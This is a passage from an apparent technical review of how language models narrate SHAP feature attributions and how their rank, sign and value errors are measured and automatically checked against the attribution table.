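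Swapping the two example borrowers' rankings would be an easy additional control. The prompt would still name the same features, but each row would have the wrong ranking. If the score stayed the same, the language model must have been using the feature names alone, not the relation between values and ranks. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used this kind of control on text tasks in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, giving each example an explanation that belonged to another one. Their language models were partly robust to the mismatch, which suggests that the content of the explanations accounted for only some of the benefit.

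The language models should also be allowed to reason before they answer. GPT-4-turbo had to return its list immediately, but a current model could write out the inequalities from each demonstration and check which ones hold for the new borrower. That could widen the gap between logistic regression and boosted trees, since only the linear rankings support such deductions.

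## Turning a supplied attribution table into prose

When the prompt includes the reference attribution, a language model only has to report it correctly. Models copy a ranking almost perfectly, but they make more mistakes when they write freely, especially when the attribution goes against common sense.

### The narrator's prompt

Later studies adapted a prompt that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues wrote in 2024. The prompt states the goal, briefly explains SHAP values and describes the dataset. It then gives a table with each feature's name, SHAP value, value for this case, average over the training data and short description. The table lists only the four features with the largest absolute SHAP values, in descending order. The prompt also gives the predicted probability and ends with rules on format and content. Under these rules, the narrative should have about ten sentences and no lists,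 make the order and direction of the four features clear, and briefly suggest why each feature might have had its effect.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) uses a different prompt, which supplies SHAP values for only three features but includes the person's whole profile. The averages it gives come from people who received the favourable decision. The narrative must address the person directly, in at most 250 words, and advise them on what to do next. It may not quote any SHAP values, so it has to describe the size of an effect with words such as "slightly" or "significantly".

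Language models describe a supplied attribution table more accurately when the prompt includes detailed rules. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also tried a short prompt with the same data but few instructions. Across four language models, 64–80% of features were in the correct position with the short prompt and 82–93% with the long one. The share with the correct direction rose from 77–92% to 96–99%.

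The next table is an invented hospital example. The predictor estimates the probability that a patient will return within 30 days of going home, which is 22% for this patient. The SHAP values are on the probability scale, so +0.11 means 11 percentage points.

| Feature | SHAP value | Patient's value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays in the past year | +0.11 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Age | −0.06 | 58 | 71 |
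| Lives alone | −0.05 | Yes | 30% of patients |
| Number of medicines | +0.03 | 9 | 6 |

A narrator might turn it into this:

> The model estimates a 22% chance that the patient will return to hospital within 30 days. The main reason is the three hospital stays in the past year, since repeated stays often point to an illness that is not under control. Living alone, the second most important factor, raised the estimate because nobody at home would notice early symptoms. The patient's age of 58, well below average, lowered it. Taking six medicines added a little to the risk.

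Living alone and age have swapped places, which is a rank error. Living alone also has a sign error, since it lowered the estimate. The number of medicines has a value error, because it is given as six, the average, instead of the patient's nine. All four features are correct, so Overlap@4 would be a perfect 1.

The sign error is the hardest to notice because most doctors would expect living alone to raise the risk. A doctor with the patient's file would spot the wrong number of medicines.

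### Copying a ranking

Geng and colleagues asked the three language models they used as narrators to return a ranked list of the 24 feature names unchanged, without reordering them based on the names' meaning or knowledge of credit risk. The models did this for 500 loans and both predictors, producing 3,000 lists. All but one matched the original exactly. In the exception, Claude-Sonnet-4.5 changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months".

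This shows that the language models can follow a strict output format. Gemini-2.5-Flash also copied all its lists correctly, although it never completed a 24-feature ranking of its own, so the length of the list can't have caused that failure.

The result provides little evidence about prose. The printed prompt contains no SHAP values, directions or borrower data, so a list could not contain a sign error or a wrong income. Without the borrower's data, the language model also had no basis for changing the ranking. A one-line program would have produced the list without the error. Geng and colleagues describe the result as evidence that the language model preserved a ranking and followed a format, not that it understood the predictor.

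### How accurate free narratives are

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested real prose explanations of predictions from random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The forests predicted whether a football team would have the Man of the Match, whether a loan applicant was a good credit risk, and whether a student would pass. Each language model narrator explained 20 cases from each of the three datasets, and members of the research team wrote narratives for the same cases. An extraction model then listed the claims in each text so that a program could compare them with the attribution table.

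The researchers repeated the process four times, and the table gives the lowest and highest percentage of correct claims.

| Writer | Rank | Sign | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4–97.5 | 98.3–98.7 | 96.2–98.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.9–90.8 | 98.3–98.8 | 98.2–98.4 |
| Mistral Large (2024) | 83.8–86.7 | 98.3–99.6 | 98.1–98.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.0–82.9 | 96.2 | 99.4–100 |
| Human writers | 93.6–96.6 | 97.1–97.5 | 93.3–95.4 |

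People conveyed the order of the features better than most of the language models did, and direction about as well. They stated fewer values correctly, perhaps partly because the researchers had asked them to avoid long decimals. The human texts presumably stayed the same in all four rounds, so the spread in the last row must come from the extraction model, whose output for the same sentences varied slightly. The spread is three percentage points for rank, so small differences between the language models on rank mean little.

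Two studies from 2026 again used random forests, but with newer language models. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) used 20 cases from each of five datasets: the earlier three, diabetes and stroke. Its figures below are for uncorrected first drafts about four features. Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school admission.

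| Study | Narrator | Rank | Sign | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and Martens | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 98.0 | 96.8 | 99.0 |
| He and Martens | GPT-5 | 93.0 | 98.0 | 98.8 |
| He and Martens | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.5 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| He and Martens | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 77.0 | 92.8 | 98.3 |
| He and Martens | Llama 3.3 70B | 69.3 | 92.0 | 99.3 |
| Van den Bulck and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4 | 98.6 | 98.9 |
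| Van den Bulck and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 90.6 | 94.4 | 99.8 |
| Van den Bulck and colleagues | Mistral Large (2025) | 80.5 | 89.7 | 95.0 |
| Van den Bulck and colleagues | Ministral 14B | 72.8 | 76.2 | 92.9 |
| Van den Bulck and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 72.5 | 71.2 | 95.5 |

The two halves of this table aren't strictly comparable. In He and Martens's study, each language model also extracted the claims from its own narratives, and a missing value counted as correct. Van den Bulck and colleagues used a single extraction model from a company that had produced none of the narrators. In both halves, though, narrators rarely get a number wrong, the better ones err most often on the order of the features, and results depend heavily on the quality of the language model. None of these models was among the strongest available by the end of 2026, so the best current narrators may well do better.

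Many narratives can contain an error even when average accuracy is high. He and Martens also used 100 narratives written by an older DeepSeek model, in which 90.0% of ranks, 95.8% of signs and 99.0% of values were correct, or about 95% of all claims. Yet the check found at least one error in 31 of the narratives. They had chosen the worst of four sets to leave room for improvement, but a bank that sends one letter to each customer should still count faulty letters rather than faulty claims.

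Ranking features correctly is also harder in longer explanations. When the same DeepSeek model covered eight features instead of four, rank accuracy fell from 85–91% to 66–78%, depending on which language model extracted the claims. Sign accuracy hardly changed. A writer can state a feature's direction in one word, but there are few natural ways to distinguish the fifth most important feature from the sixth. Some of the recorded rank errors are cases of vague wording. One football narrative that He and Martens print says the second most important feature "slightly" improved the team's chances and calls the third a "minor" boost, and readers could reasonably disagree about which is larger.

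### Tables with the signs reversed

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also tested whether a narrator would follow a table that was clearly wrong. They reversed the order of the four features and gave each feature the opposite sign, but left the feature values, averages and descriptions alone. The sizes of the SHAP values stayed in their original places. Applied to the hospital example, this gives:

| Place | Original table | SHAP value | Altered table | SHAP value |
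|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospital stays | +0.11 | Number of medicines | −0.11 |
| 2 | Age | −0.06 | Lives alone | +0.06 |
| 3 | Lives alone | −0.05 | Age | +0.05 |
| 4 | Number of medicines | +0.03 | Hospital stays | −0.03 |

In the altered table, three recent hospital stays lower the risk and being younger than average raises it. A narrator that followed this table would get every rank and sign wrong when scored against the original.

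The narrators did follow the altered order. Only 1% to 6% of ranks matched the original table, and at least 97% of the values were still correct. But many of the signs came out as they had been before the alteration:

| Narrator | Signs as in the original table |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 29–31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24–27% |
| Mistral Large (2024) | 15–18% |

In each round of 60 narratives with four features each, the narrators restored between 36 and 75 of the 240 signs. The same narrators got at most 4% of signs wrong with ordinary tables, so about 4% would have been expected here. On the German loan data alone, each narrator restored an average of between 21% and 40% of signs.

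The researchers suggest that the language models replaced the altered information with what seemed sensible. The altered prompts required them to explain, for example, why scoring five goals made a team less likely to win the award. Language models are known to favour what they learned in training over a prompt that contradicts it. This would also explain why the alteration did not affect the order of the features, since most people have a firm view on whether goals help a team but not on whether goals matter more than possession.

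For more evidence, the researchers pooled 320 altered narratives about students. The narrators most often changed the sign for the number of courses the student had failed before, and it is hard to see why past failures would help. The changes mostly went in the intuitive direction, but this is weak evidence, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because a changed sign can only go back to the original one, and most of the original signs were intuitive.

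The extraction model, GPT-4o, could have caused part of the effect. It is a language model with the same common sense, and it read the narratives without seeing the SHAP values. If a sentence was vague about direction, GPT-4o might have filled in the sensible one. The researchers had checked that it flagged faulty narratives, but a single detected error was enough to flag one, so GPT-4o could have corrected a sign or two in a narrative and still passed.

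That is probably not the whole explanation, though. The same extraction model processed all the narratives, yet it found about half as many restored signs in Mistral's as in Llama's. He and Martens also read faulty narratives and found that narrators had made the same error with unaltered tables. For one student, a lack of family support had raised the predicted chance of passing, but the narrative presented it as a disadvantage. Reading the restored signs in a few dozen narratives could settle the question for the 2024 experiment.

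In this experiment, the restored signs were right about the predictor only because the researchers had falsified the table. A narrator cannot distinguish a falsified attribution from a true but surprising one, so it would change the sign of both. This could hide an oddity such as the LightGBM model's higher repayment estimates for loans with high interest rates.

Neither of the two newer studies altered its tables. Geng and colleagues list shuffled rankings and decoy features (made-up features added to the table) as tests they did not run, and note that these would be most informative if the prompt also contained the borrower's data. A good test would flip one sign per table, score the narrative against the altered table, and include a condition with codes in place of feature names. If narrators restore the original sign because of what the feature means, they should stop doing so when they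 see only codes.

### True attributions that sound wrong

Real tables contain enough surprising attributions to give some idea of how newer narrators handle them. In Van den Bulck and colleagues' German loan data, three values that sound bad lowered the predicted risk: no checking account, no known savings, and a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o-mini never described any of them correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time.

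The researchers call this kind of mistake a plausible falsehood. In the most common form, the explanation gives a feature that helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. This accounted for 86% of all sign errors. The two small models misrepresented more than half of the helpful features this way, compared with 3% for Claude.

The decision itself also seems to lead narrators into these errors. The threshold for assigning remedial classes was an estimated 10% risk of failing, so a student could be assigned them even when the main features all lowered the estimate, as happened in a third of the student cases. A faithful narrative would have to say that the student's strongest features were all favourable but the estimate was still above the threshold. Ministral and Mistral Large often invented a weakness instead, telling students who had never failed a course that they had "faced challenges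 in the past".

Earlier tests would have missed much of this because they mixed favourable and unfavourable predictions. This may be one reason why Mistral Large got at least 98% of its signs right in 2024 but its successor got only 90% right in 2026, although the datasets and prompts also differed. A lender should test a narrator on refusals before using it to write refusal letters.

### Differences between social groups

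Errors that depend on particular feature values affect some groups more than others, because those values are more common in some groups. Van den Bulck and colleagues compared these errors across groups defined by sex, age, health and race. None of their predictors used these attributes. They wrote three versions of each prompt: one with the person's real attributes, one without them, and one with a single attribute changed.

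In the Saudi employment data, having one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o-mini described it as counting against the employee in 37 of 39 narratives, apparently based on the assumption that more experience means more commitment. About half of the women had one to five years of experience, compared with a quarter of the men. As a result, far more women than men received a wrong explanation. The table shows this and other significant differences.

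| Narrator | Correct claim | More errors | Fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Direction of an employee's top feature | Women, 37% | Men, 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Direction of an employee's top feature | Aged 21–30, 34% | Older, 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Which feature mattered most for a loan | Women, 65% | Men, 90% |
| Ministral 14B | Direction of a student's top three features | Poorer health, 56% | Better health, 75% |
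| Mistral Large (2025) | Direction of a student's top three features | Poorer health, 83% | Better health, 92% |

The difference came from the feature values, not from bias about the group. When the researchers relabelled the young employees as older, the share of correct directions stayed about the same (34% and 32%). The student prompts didn't mention health, but students in poorer health were more likely to have all three top features favourable, so that the narrator had to look for a weakness.

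Leaving out the protected attributes didn't prevent these errors, and it made one of them more common. GPT-4o-mini sometimes replaced an employee's real value with the most common value among promoted employees and based its explanation on that. For example, it told some employees with outside job offers that they had few. In one group of 38 cases, this happened 6 times when the prompt included the protected attributes and 20 times when it did not. The researchers found 19 significant differences in accuracy between groups or prompt versions, none for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1.

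Better narrators did mention different things to different groups. Claude told 38% of non-white law school applicants, but only 12% of white ones, that their race and gender had played no role in the decision. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the figure fell to 10%. The prompt also does not fully support this reassurance. The predictor never received the applicant's race, but other features can be correlated with it.

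These disclaimers take up space in a 250-word text. Claude's narratives mentioned 11% of the applicant's features outside the top three when they included a disclaimer, and 24% when they didn't. Non-white applicants therefore learned less about their own case when the prompt included their race.

GPT-4o-mini made a more serious mistake when it claimed that students' health affected the outcome, although the prompt stated that the predictor had not used health. It mentioned health in 28% of narratives for students in poorer health and in 2% of the others, and nearly half of these mentions made that claim. The study's accuracy scores barely reflect this error because sign accuracy covers only the three supplied features and a correctly stated health rating counts as a correct value.

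GPT-4.1 also wrote somewhat less positively to boys than to girls about their remedial classes, and changing only the label from "girl" to "boy" made its tone less positive. Only Claude and GPT-4.1 with the protected attributes left out showed no significant difference between groups on any measure. But with 100 cases per dataset, the study could have missed smaller differences.

### Reasons that no table contains

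A false claim about health is easy to recognize as an addition because health is not in the attribution, but most additions are harder to spot. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues cite a narrative in which a team's many fouls lowered its chances "because aggressive play is generally not appreciated in football". The SHAP table supports the claim that the fouls lowered the team's chances, but it contains nothing about aggression or what people appreciate. Neither does the random forest, which only tests whether the number of fouls is above some threshold.

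The hospital narrative has two such reasons, the illness that is not under control and the empty home. Both may be true of patients in general, but a reader could easily think the predictor used them, and nothing in the text separates them from the facts in the table.

Narrators add these reasons because they are prompted to. This is understandable, since a list of influences without reasons is hardly more readable than the table. The usual accuracy scores don't cover the reasons. Van den Bulck and colleagues print Claude's explanation of a loan refusal, which scores 100% on rank, sign and value. Claude writes that a low account balance suggests little financial cushion, which is a guess about why the balance mattered. It also writes that a "critical" credit history did no harm because over 40% of approved borrowers had one. The direction is right, but the argument also needs the share among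 refused borrowers. If that share were 60%, the comparison would suggest that the history counted against the applicant.

When an attribution is surprising, a narrator can report its sign correctly and still invent a reason for it. He and Martens quote a narrative about a student whose lack of absences had slightly lowered the predicted chance of passing. The narrator reported this correctly but added that "perfect attendance may signal other unmeasured factors", a claim nobody could check against the table or the predictor.

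Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to detect bad reasons automatically using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. They rewrote 47 reasons from narratives by hand to make them unreasonable, and perplexity rose for 42 of them, as expected. They then measured the perplexity of the narratives with reversed signs, which should have contained many bad reasons. Perplexity fell in every round for two of the four narrators and showed no consistent change for the other two.

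When the sign is reversed, a narrator probably writes a new reason that sounds natural rather than just negating the usual one. This is easy for some features. For example, a busy social life could plausibly help or harm a student's grades, so a fluent writer can defend either sign. A sensible reason is therefore no evidence that the direction is correct.

Asking for reasons may also cause sign errors, since a narrator that must justify a surprising sign may change the sign instead. The comparison of long and short prompts can't show whether this happens, because the long prompt both asked for reasons and stressed rank and direction. Running the long prompt on the same tables with and without the request for reasons would isolate the effect of that request.

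## Checking the prose against the attribution table

A bank or hospital can check a narrator's text for mistakes about rank, sign and value because it still has the attribution table that went into the prompt. Few people would catch these mistakes just by reading the text. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk explanations, prints a paragraph about a borrower that reads smoothly and gives the right risk band. It lists age, income, home ownership and the plan to spend the loan on a business venture as reasons for the high risk. But in the attribution the language model received, three of these four factors (age, income and the purpose of the loan) lowered the risk. The paragraph also left out the loan amount, which had raised the risk.

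### From sentences to claims

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues automated the comparison between text and table, and He and Martens later built it into a system that repairs faulty narratives. It works like this:

1. An extraction model reads the narrative. Its prompt describes the dataset and the features but leaves out the SHAP values, so it can't copy the right answers.
2. For each feature in the text, it returns the position in the order of importance, the direction, the value and any reason given. If the text has only a word such as "many", it returns no value.
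3. An ordinary program compares the positions, directions and values with the table.
4. For each mismatch, the program reports the feature and the type of error. The system then sends the narrative back for revision or rejects it.

Here is an invented narrative about the hospital patient from the previous section:

> The model estimates a 22% chance that the patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Four hospital stays in the past year raised the estimate most. Living alone and being fairly young lowered it, and taking many medicines lowered it slightly.

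The next table sets the extracted claims beside the correct entries.

| Feature | Position: text / table | Direction: text / table | Value: text / table | Error reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 1 / 1 | Raised / raised | 4 / 3 | Value |
| Lives alone | 2 / 3 | Lowered / lowered | Yes / yes | Rank |
| Age | 3 / 2 | Lowered / lowered | None / 58 | Rank |
| Number of medicines | 4 / 4 | Lowered / raised | None / 9 | Sign |

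The sign score is 3/4, and the rank score is 2/4 because one swap counts as two rank errors. The text may not contain a rank error, since "and so did" doesn't indicate which of the two features mattered more, and their SHAP values differ by only one percentage point. But the extraction model has to return a position for each feature, and it usually follows the order in which they are mentioned.

The value score depends on how the researchers treat the two missing values. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues count only stated values, and one of the two is right, so the score is 0.50. He and Martens count missing values as correct, which makes the score 3/4, or 0.75. If a narrator states half of all values and gets a tenth of those wrong, the first rule gives 90% and the second gives 95%. A narrator that never stated a number would have no score under the first rule and would score 100% under the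 second. A value score therefore means little without the number of stated values.

### How far to trust the extraction model

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested GPT-4o as an extraction model in two ways. They first shuffled the SHAP values among the four features in 60 tables and had GPT-4o write a narrative from each shuffled table. Judged against the original tables, these narratives should all have contained errors, and the check flagged all 60. The researchers then ran the check on 60 narratives that members of their team had written from correct tables. It flagged eight, and they found real mistakes or unclear wording in seven of these and a false alarm in one. They assumed that the other 52 were correct because the check had missed nothing in the first test, which gives one false alarm among 53 correct narratives.

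Because these samples are small, the true detection rate could be as low as 94% and the false alarm rate as high as 10%.

The first test was also easy, because one detected error was enough to flag a narrative and 17 of the 23 ways to reshuffle four values move at least three of them. If each moved value led to one error and GPT-4o missed one error in five, independently of the others, it would still have had a 43% chance of flagging all 60 narratives. The test therefore provides little evidence of how reliably GPT-4o flags narratives with just one wrong sign.

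Extraction models also give different results for the same text. In He and Martens's study, five language models each extracted ranks, signs and values from the same 100 narratives five times. The share of correct ranks varied from 84.7% in one of Llama's runs to 92.2% in one of DeepSeek's, while the results for signs and values varied much less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same rank score in every run, which makes it consistent but not necessarily accurate.

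### Sending the errors back to the narrator

He and Martens tested whether a narrator could correct its errors if given a list of them. They started with the previous section's 100 narratives, which an older DeepSeek model had written. The narrator received the draft, the feedback and its original prompt, which included the SHAP table, and could revise each narrative twice. They ran five designs with each of five language models, using one model for all the roles in each run.

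The designs differ in the feedback the narrator receives. In the simplest, the feedback gives only the features with errors and the type of each error. A "critic" adds the correction, such as moving a sentence or changing an influence from positive to negative. One version of the critic uses a language model to condense these instructions, and the other uses only a program. The last two designs add a coherence reviewer, a language model that suggests ways to improve the flow. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which flagged 30 of the drafts, compared with 31 in the first check of the same drafts.

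| Feedback | Flagged: drafts → first revision → second revision | Final rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Feature and type of error | 30 → 6 → 3 | 99.0% |
| Critic with language model | 30 → 13 → 9 | 96.0% |
| Critic without language model | 30 → 10 → 8 | 96.0% |
| Critic with language model, plus coherence reviewer | 30 → 20 → 28 | 86.0% |
| Critic without language model, plus coherence reviewer | 30 → 22 → 25 | 87.8% |

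Oddly, Claude did best with the vaguest feedback. He and Martens read the narratives that were still flagged and found that many were arguably correct but, like the football narrative in the previous section, too vague about the order. The critic had told Claude to move sentences and, in some cases, to change nothing else. With the vaguest feedback, Claude was free to reword the text, and it added phrases such as "the second most impactful factor" that made the order clear. He and Martens conclude that the designs with a critic were actually about as good.

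The critic's feedback could also be impossible to act on. One draft about a student discussed the four features in the right order but introduced the last with "most critically". The extraction model ranked that feature second, so the critic's feedback prescribed a sentence order that the draft already had, and Claude changed nothing. The simple feedback was instead too vague for a loan narrative with a wrong value for savings. It reported a value error without giving the right value, which Claude never found, although it was in the table in its prompt.

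Weaker language models needed the critic more. The next table shows how many narratives were still flagged after the second revision, first with one extraction model and then with five that vote.

| Feedback | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral Medium 3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature and type of error | 3 / 1 | 6 / 4 | 14 / 15 | 21 / 7 | 23 / 15 |
| Critic with language model | 9 / 6 | 9 / 7 | 5 / 9 | 8 / 3 | 13 / 7 |
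| Critic without language model | 8 / 6 | 10 / 8 | 7 / 7 | 5 / 8 | 12 / 8 |
| Critic with language model, plus coherence reviewer | 28 / 23 | 25 / 17 | 21 / 23 | 47 / 40 | 28 / 26 |
| Critic without language model, plus coherence reviewer | 25 / 20 | 24 / 14 | 24 / 32 | 41 / 39 | 35 / 27 |

DeepSeek had 14 flagged narratives with the simple feedback, and in ten of them the problem was that the feedback didn't contain the correction. The critic that used a language model did no better overall than the one that didn't, so the extra model calls seem unnecessary.

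The coherence reviewer harmed faithfulness the most. It received the narrative but not the SHAP table, and it often suggested grouping the favourable features together. For one loan, it suggested moving to the end a sentence about other instalment plans, the one unfavourable factor in a run of favourable ones. That reads better but changes the apparent order of importance. Mistral's rank accuracy fell from about 90% to 75% with this reviewer. The reviewer occasionally suggested reversing a feature's direction to match common sense, though sign accuracy still rose overall for most models. It also made useful suggestions, such as deleting "slightly" from a sentence about the most influential factor. A safer design would accept a stylistic change only if the new text still passed the check against the table.

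Voting helped with a different problem. A single extraction model sometimes misread a correct narrative, so all five language models extracted the claims and the majority decided. This improved overall accuracy in most of the 25 combinations. For Claude with the simple feedback, it left one flagged narrative, the one with the wrong value for savings. But voting can't help when most of the models make the same mistake. He and Martens examined 18 misreadings that survived the vote in Claude's runs. In ten, two of the five models were right, in four only one was, and in four none was. DeepSeek was right in 13 of the 18. Voting didn't improve most of DeepSeek's own runs, because weaker models could outvote it.

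More revisions don't help much. He and Martens let the critic that doesn't use a language model run for up to nine revisions, but most language models stopped improving after two. After the final revision, 27 narratives across the five language models were still flagged, 23 of them because of misreadings. Longer explanations were harder to repair. With eight features instead of four, the final rank accuracy was 97% for DeepSeek and 94% for Claude, but only 80% to 83% for the other three models.

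### A loop that grades itself

In He and Martens's study, the extraction model that supplied the feedback also produced the final score. The narrator revised each text until that model found no errors, so revision stopped only when the score was good. Any error the extraction model missed stayed in the text and counted as correct.

Suppose the checker misses one faulty narrative in ten. If it flags 30 drafts, about 33 are faulty, and the three it misses are never revised. Those three would raise the number of faulty narratives reported for Claude with the simple feedback from three to six. Voting doesn't remove the problem, because the same five voters supply both the feedback and the score.

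He and Martens chose not to study errors that the check missed. They say there were too many unflagged narratives to read by hand, and they cite an earlier test in which the check flagged all 60 narratives. But that test used GPT-4o, which was not one of their five extraction models, and most of its narratives contained several errors. They did read the flagged narratives, so their account of false alarms is much better supported than their final accuracy figures.

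In the runs without voting, the same language model also served as both narrator and extraction model, so it probably applied the same assumptions in both roles. If a text says only that past failures "played a part", the model will interpret this in both roles as meaning that they counted against the student. The text then passes if the table agrees, even though the text never stated a direction.

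The loop probably improves narratives. The numbered rankings that Claude added would help a human reader too, and the researchers saw wrong signs disappear. To estimate the remaining errors fairly, someone outside the loop, such as a person with the SHAP table, would need to read a random sample of the narratives that passed. If a sample of 300 had no errors, the true share of faulty narratives would most likely be below about 1%. The sample should include plenty of surprising attributions, because narrators tend to get those wrong.

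### Checking that the numbers add up

An explanation that states exact contributions is easier to check than one that calls them "slight" or "minor". Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, trained a small language model to imitate a statistical model and explain the results. The statistical model estimated how much advanced mathematics courses would raise a student's chance of going to a four-year college. For one student, the breakdown in percentage points was:

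22.9 − 4.6 − 4.1 + 3.8 + 3.1 − 1.6 + 2.0 = 21.5

The sum starts from the average effect and adds four terms, for the type of school, the student's mathematics score, the family's social and economic status, and the student's own expectations. It then adds an interaction between the mathematics score and the school climate, and a remainder that the method can't assign to any feature. Ordinary SHAP values have neither a remainder nor a separate line for an interaction, so this breakdown supports a sentence about a joint effect that a SHAP table could not.

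Their audit checks that the sum is right, that each cited feature appears with its value and signed contribution, and that every number in the text comes from the breakdown. For 1,834 students whose data the language model had not seen in training, 98.8% of the explanations passed every check. Most of the rest had small errors, such as a direction word that didn't match the sign of a minor contribution.

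This figure is less impressive than it looks, because the audit compared each text with a breakdown that the small language model had produced itself. In a separate comparison, the small language model and the statistical model gave the same most important factor for only 81% of students. Nearly all of the explanations for the other 19% must still have passed the audit. The same check would be a stronger test for the narrators in the previous section, because their breakdown comes from the predictor.

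Pan and colleagues also ran simulations with 21 features, where they knew which ones truly influenced the outcome. Three of the features changed the size of the effect. When the small language model learned from the true effects, its explanations included no irrelevant features. When it learned from a realistic statistical model, an average of about 26% of the features in its explanations were irrelevant, though this varied widely across the five runs. Around 99.8% of the explanations passed the audit in both conditions.

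Those irrelevant features may not be errors by the language model. They appeared in the statistical model's own breakdowns at almost the same rate, 25%, because that model had fitted noise as if it were a real influence. An explanation that includes them for this reason is faithful to the statistical model but wrong about the students, and checking the text against the table can't reveal that error.

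### How much of the attribution the text covers

Claim extraction and arithmetic audits test what a text contains, so a narrative can pass by leaving things out. A coverage measure tests for omissions. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, used one for explanations of the predicted risk that a heart-failure patient in intensive care would die in hospital:

coverage = (sum of |φ| for the important features that the text mentions) / (sum of |φ| for all important features)

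Here |φ| is the absolute SHAP value, and a feature counts as important if |φ| is at least 0.01. In the hospital example, the four absolute values add up to 0.25. A narrative that mentioned only the hospital stays and the age would cover (0.11 + 0.06) / 0.25, or 68%. Leaving out the number of medicines would lower coverage by only 12 points. This measure improves on Overlap@K, which weights all omissions equally.

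However, coverage depends only on whether the text mentions a feature, so the narrative at the start of this section has 100% coverage despite a wrong value, a wrong sign and a doubtful order.

NEURON's explanations had an average coverage of 0.942. A stricter score, the share of features for which the name, value and direction were all correct, was 0.718. Some of the gap comes from weighting rather than wrong claims, because the stricter score counts small features as much as large ones. Both scores come from 30 explanations generated from one fixed set of patient data and SHAP values, so they are weak evidence about other patients. The researchers also scored each explanation against SHAP values slightly different from those in its prompt, which may have lowered both figures.

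### Language models as graders

A simpler approach is to have a language model grade the narrative against the table. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to write narratives and, with a separate prompt, to grade them. The grader scored accuracy as 0 or 1, completeness from 0 to 2, and how well the style matched a few sample texts. A program scored conciseness by counting words. If a narrative scores too low, the system can show the user the original SHAP chart instead.

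At first, the GPT-4o grader marked accurate narratives as inaccurate if they left out some of the values, and it regularly missed wrong directions when the values were correct. Zytek and colleagues added instructions about both problems and had GPT-4o reason step by step before grading. Eight of the 50 narratives in their accuracy test set had a wrong direction, so even a grader that caught all eight could still miss as many as 37% of such errors in general.

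Each narrative was graded five times, and at least four of the five grades always agreed. This rules out random grading but not a repeated mistake, since a grader that always overlooks the same wrong sign would still give consistent grades.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues give reason to doubt such grades. They had a language model rate the faithfulness of NEURON's explanations and of a plain text version of the SHAP values. The plain version should have scored close to 1, since it contained little besides those values. It scored 0.753, and NEURON's explanations scored 0.761. The researchers note that small variations in the SHAP values between runs may have lowered the plain version's score, but it seems more likely that the grader was responding partly to the quality of the writing.

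Claim extraction also uses a language model, but only to read the explanation. The program reports the feature and the type of error, so a person can find the sentence and check whether the report is right. With only a grade of 0, they would have to trust the grade or investigate from scratch.

Two further tests apply to a whole system rather than to single claims. *DISSOLVR* (2026), a system that predicts how well chemicals dissolve, used the first, comparing 30 explanations of a trained predictor with explanations of one whose settings were random. The two sets agreed very little, so the language model was evidently using the evidence in its prompt rather than repeating general chemistry. However, a language model that reversed every sign would get the same result. The second is the prediction test that Kim and colleagues used, in which a language model reads the explanations, where earlier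 studies had used people or specially trained models. This test doesn't need an attribution table, but a poor score doesn't identify the faulty sentence.

### Prompt rules and human review at a bank

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that OCBC, a bank in Singapore, uses daily to find money mules, people whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and pass them on. A LightGBM predictor with 280 features scores the customers, and a language model explains each alert from the ten largest SHAP values. Analysts confirmed money mules in 89% of the alerts, compared with 61% under the bank's old rules. The higher rate is a success for the predictor but provides no evidence about the accuracy of the explanations.

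The bank controls the text mainly through the prompt. The language model may cite only the ten features it receives, must not speculate, and must fill in a fixed form that lists each warning sign with the names of the features behind it. Analysts can rate the explanations, and experts review them periodically. The paper doesn't describe any automatic comparison with the SHAP values.

Before choosing a language model, the bank had evaluators rate three of them on 20 confirmed cases, without knowing which model had written which text. The average ratings for factual accuracy were 4.20 out of 5 for GPT-OSS-120B, 3.65 for Qwen3-Next-80B and 2.55 for Gemma-3-27B. The most common errors were exaggerated SHAP values, some ten times too large, and misunderstandings of the ratio between incoming and outgoing money. The bank responded with stricter prompts and human review, but Zhang and colleagues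 acknowledge that some errors will still get through.

A few lines of code would catch a SHAP value that is ten times too large. The fixed form makes this especially easy because the program already contains the mapping from each warning sign to its features.

Other errors need a person to catch them. One of the printed explanations says that the "entity" has been around for over 32 years and suggests that someone may be misusing established accounts. The predictor's most important feature overall is the number of days since the customer's birth, so the figure could well be the customer's age. If so, a program would confirm the number but miss that the explanation misstates what it measures. The analyst confirmed this case as a money mule, which shows that the alert was right but not that the explanation was.

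The next table compares the checks by the kind of claim they can verify.

| Check | Features included | Order | Direction | Feature value | Size of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim extraction | Only those in the text | Yes, if the wording is clear | Yes | If stated | No |
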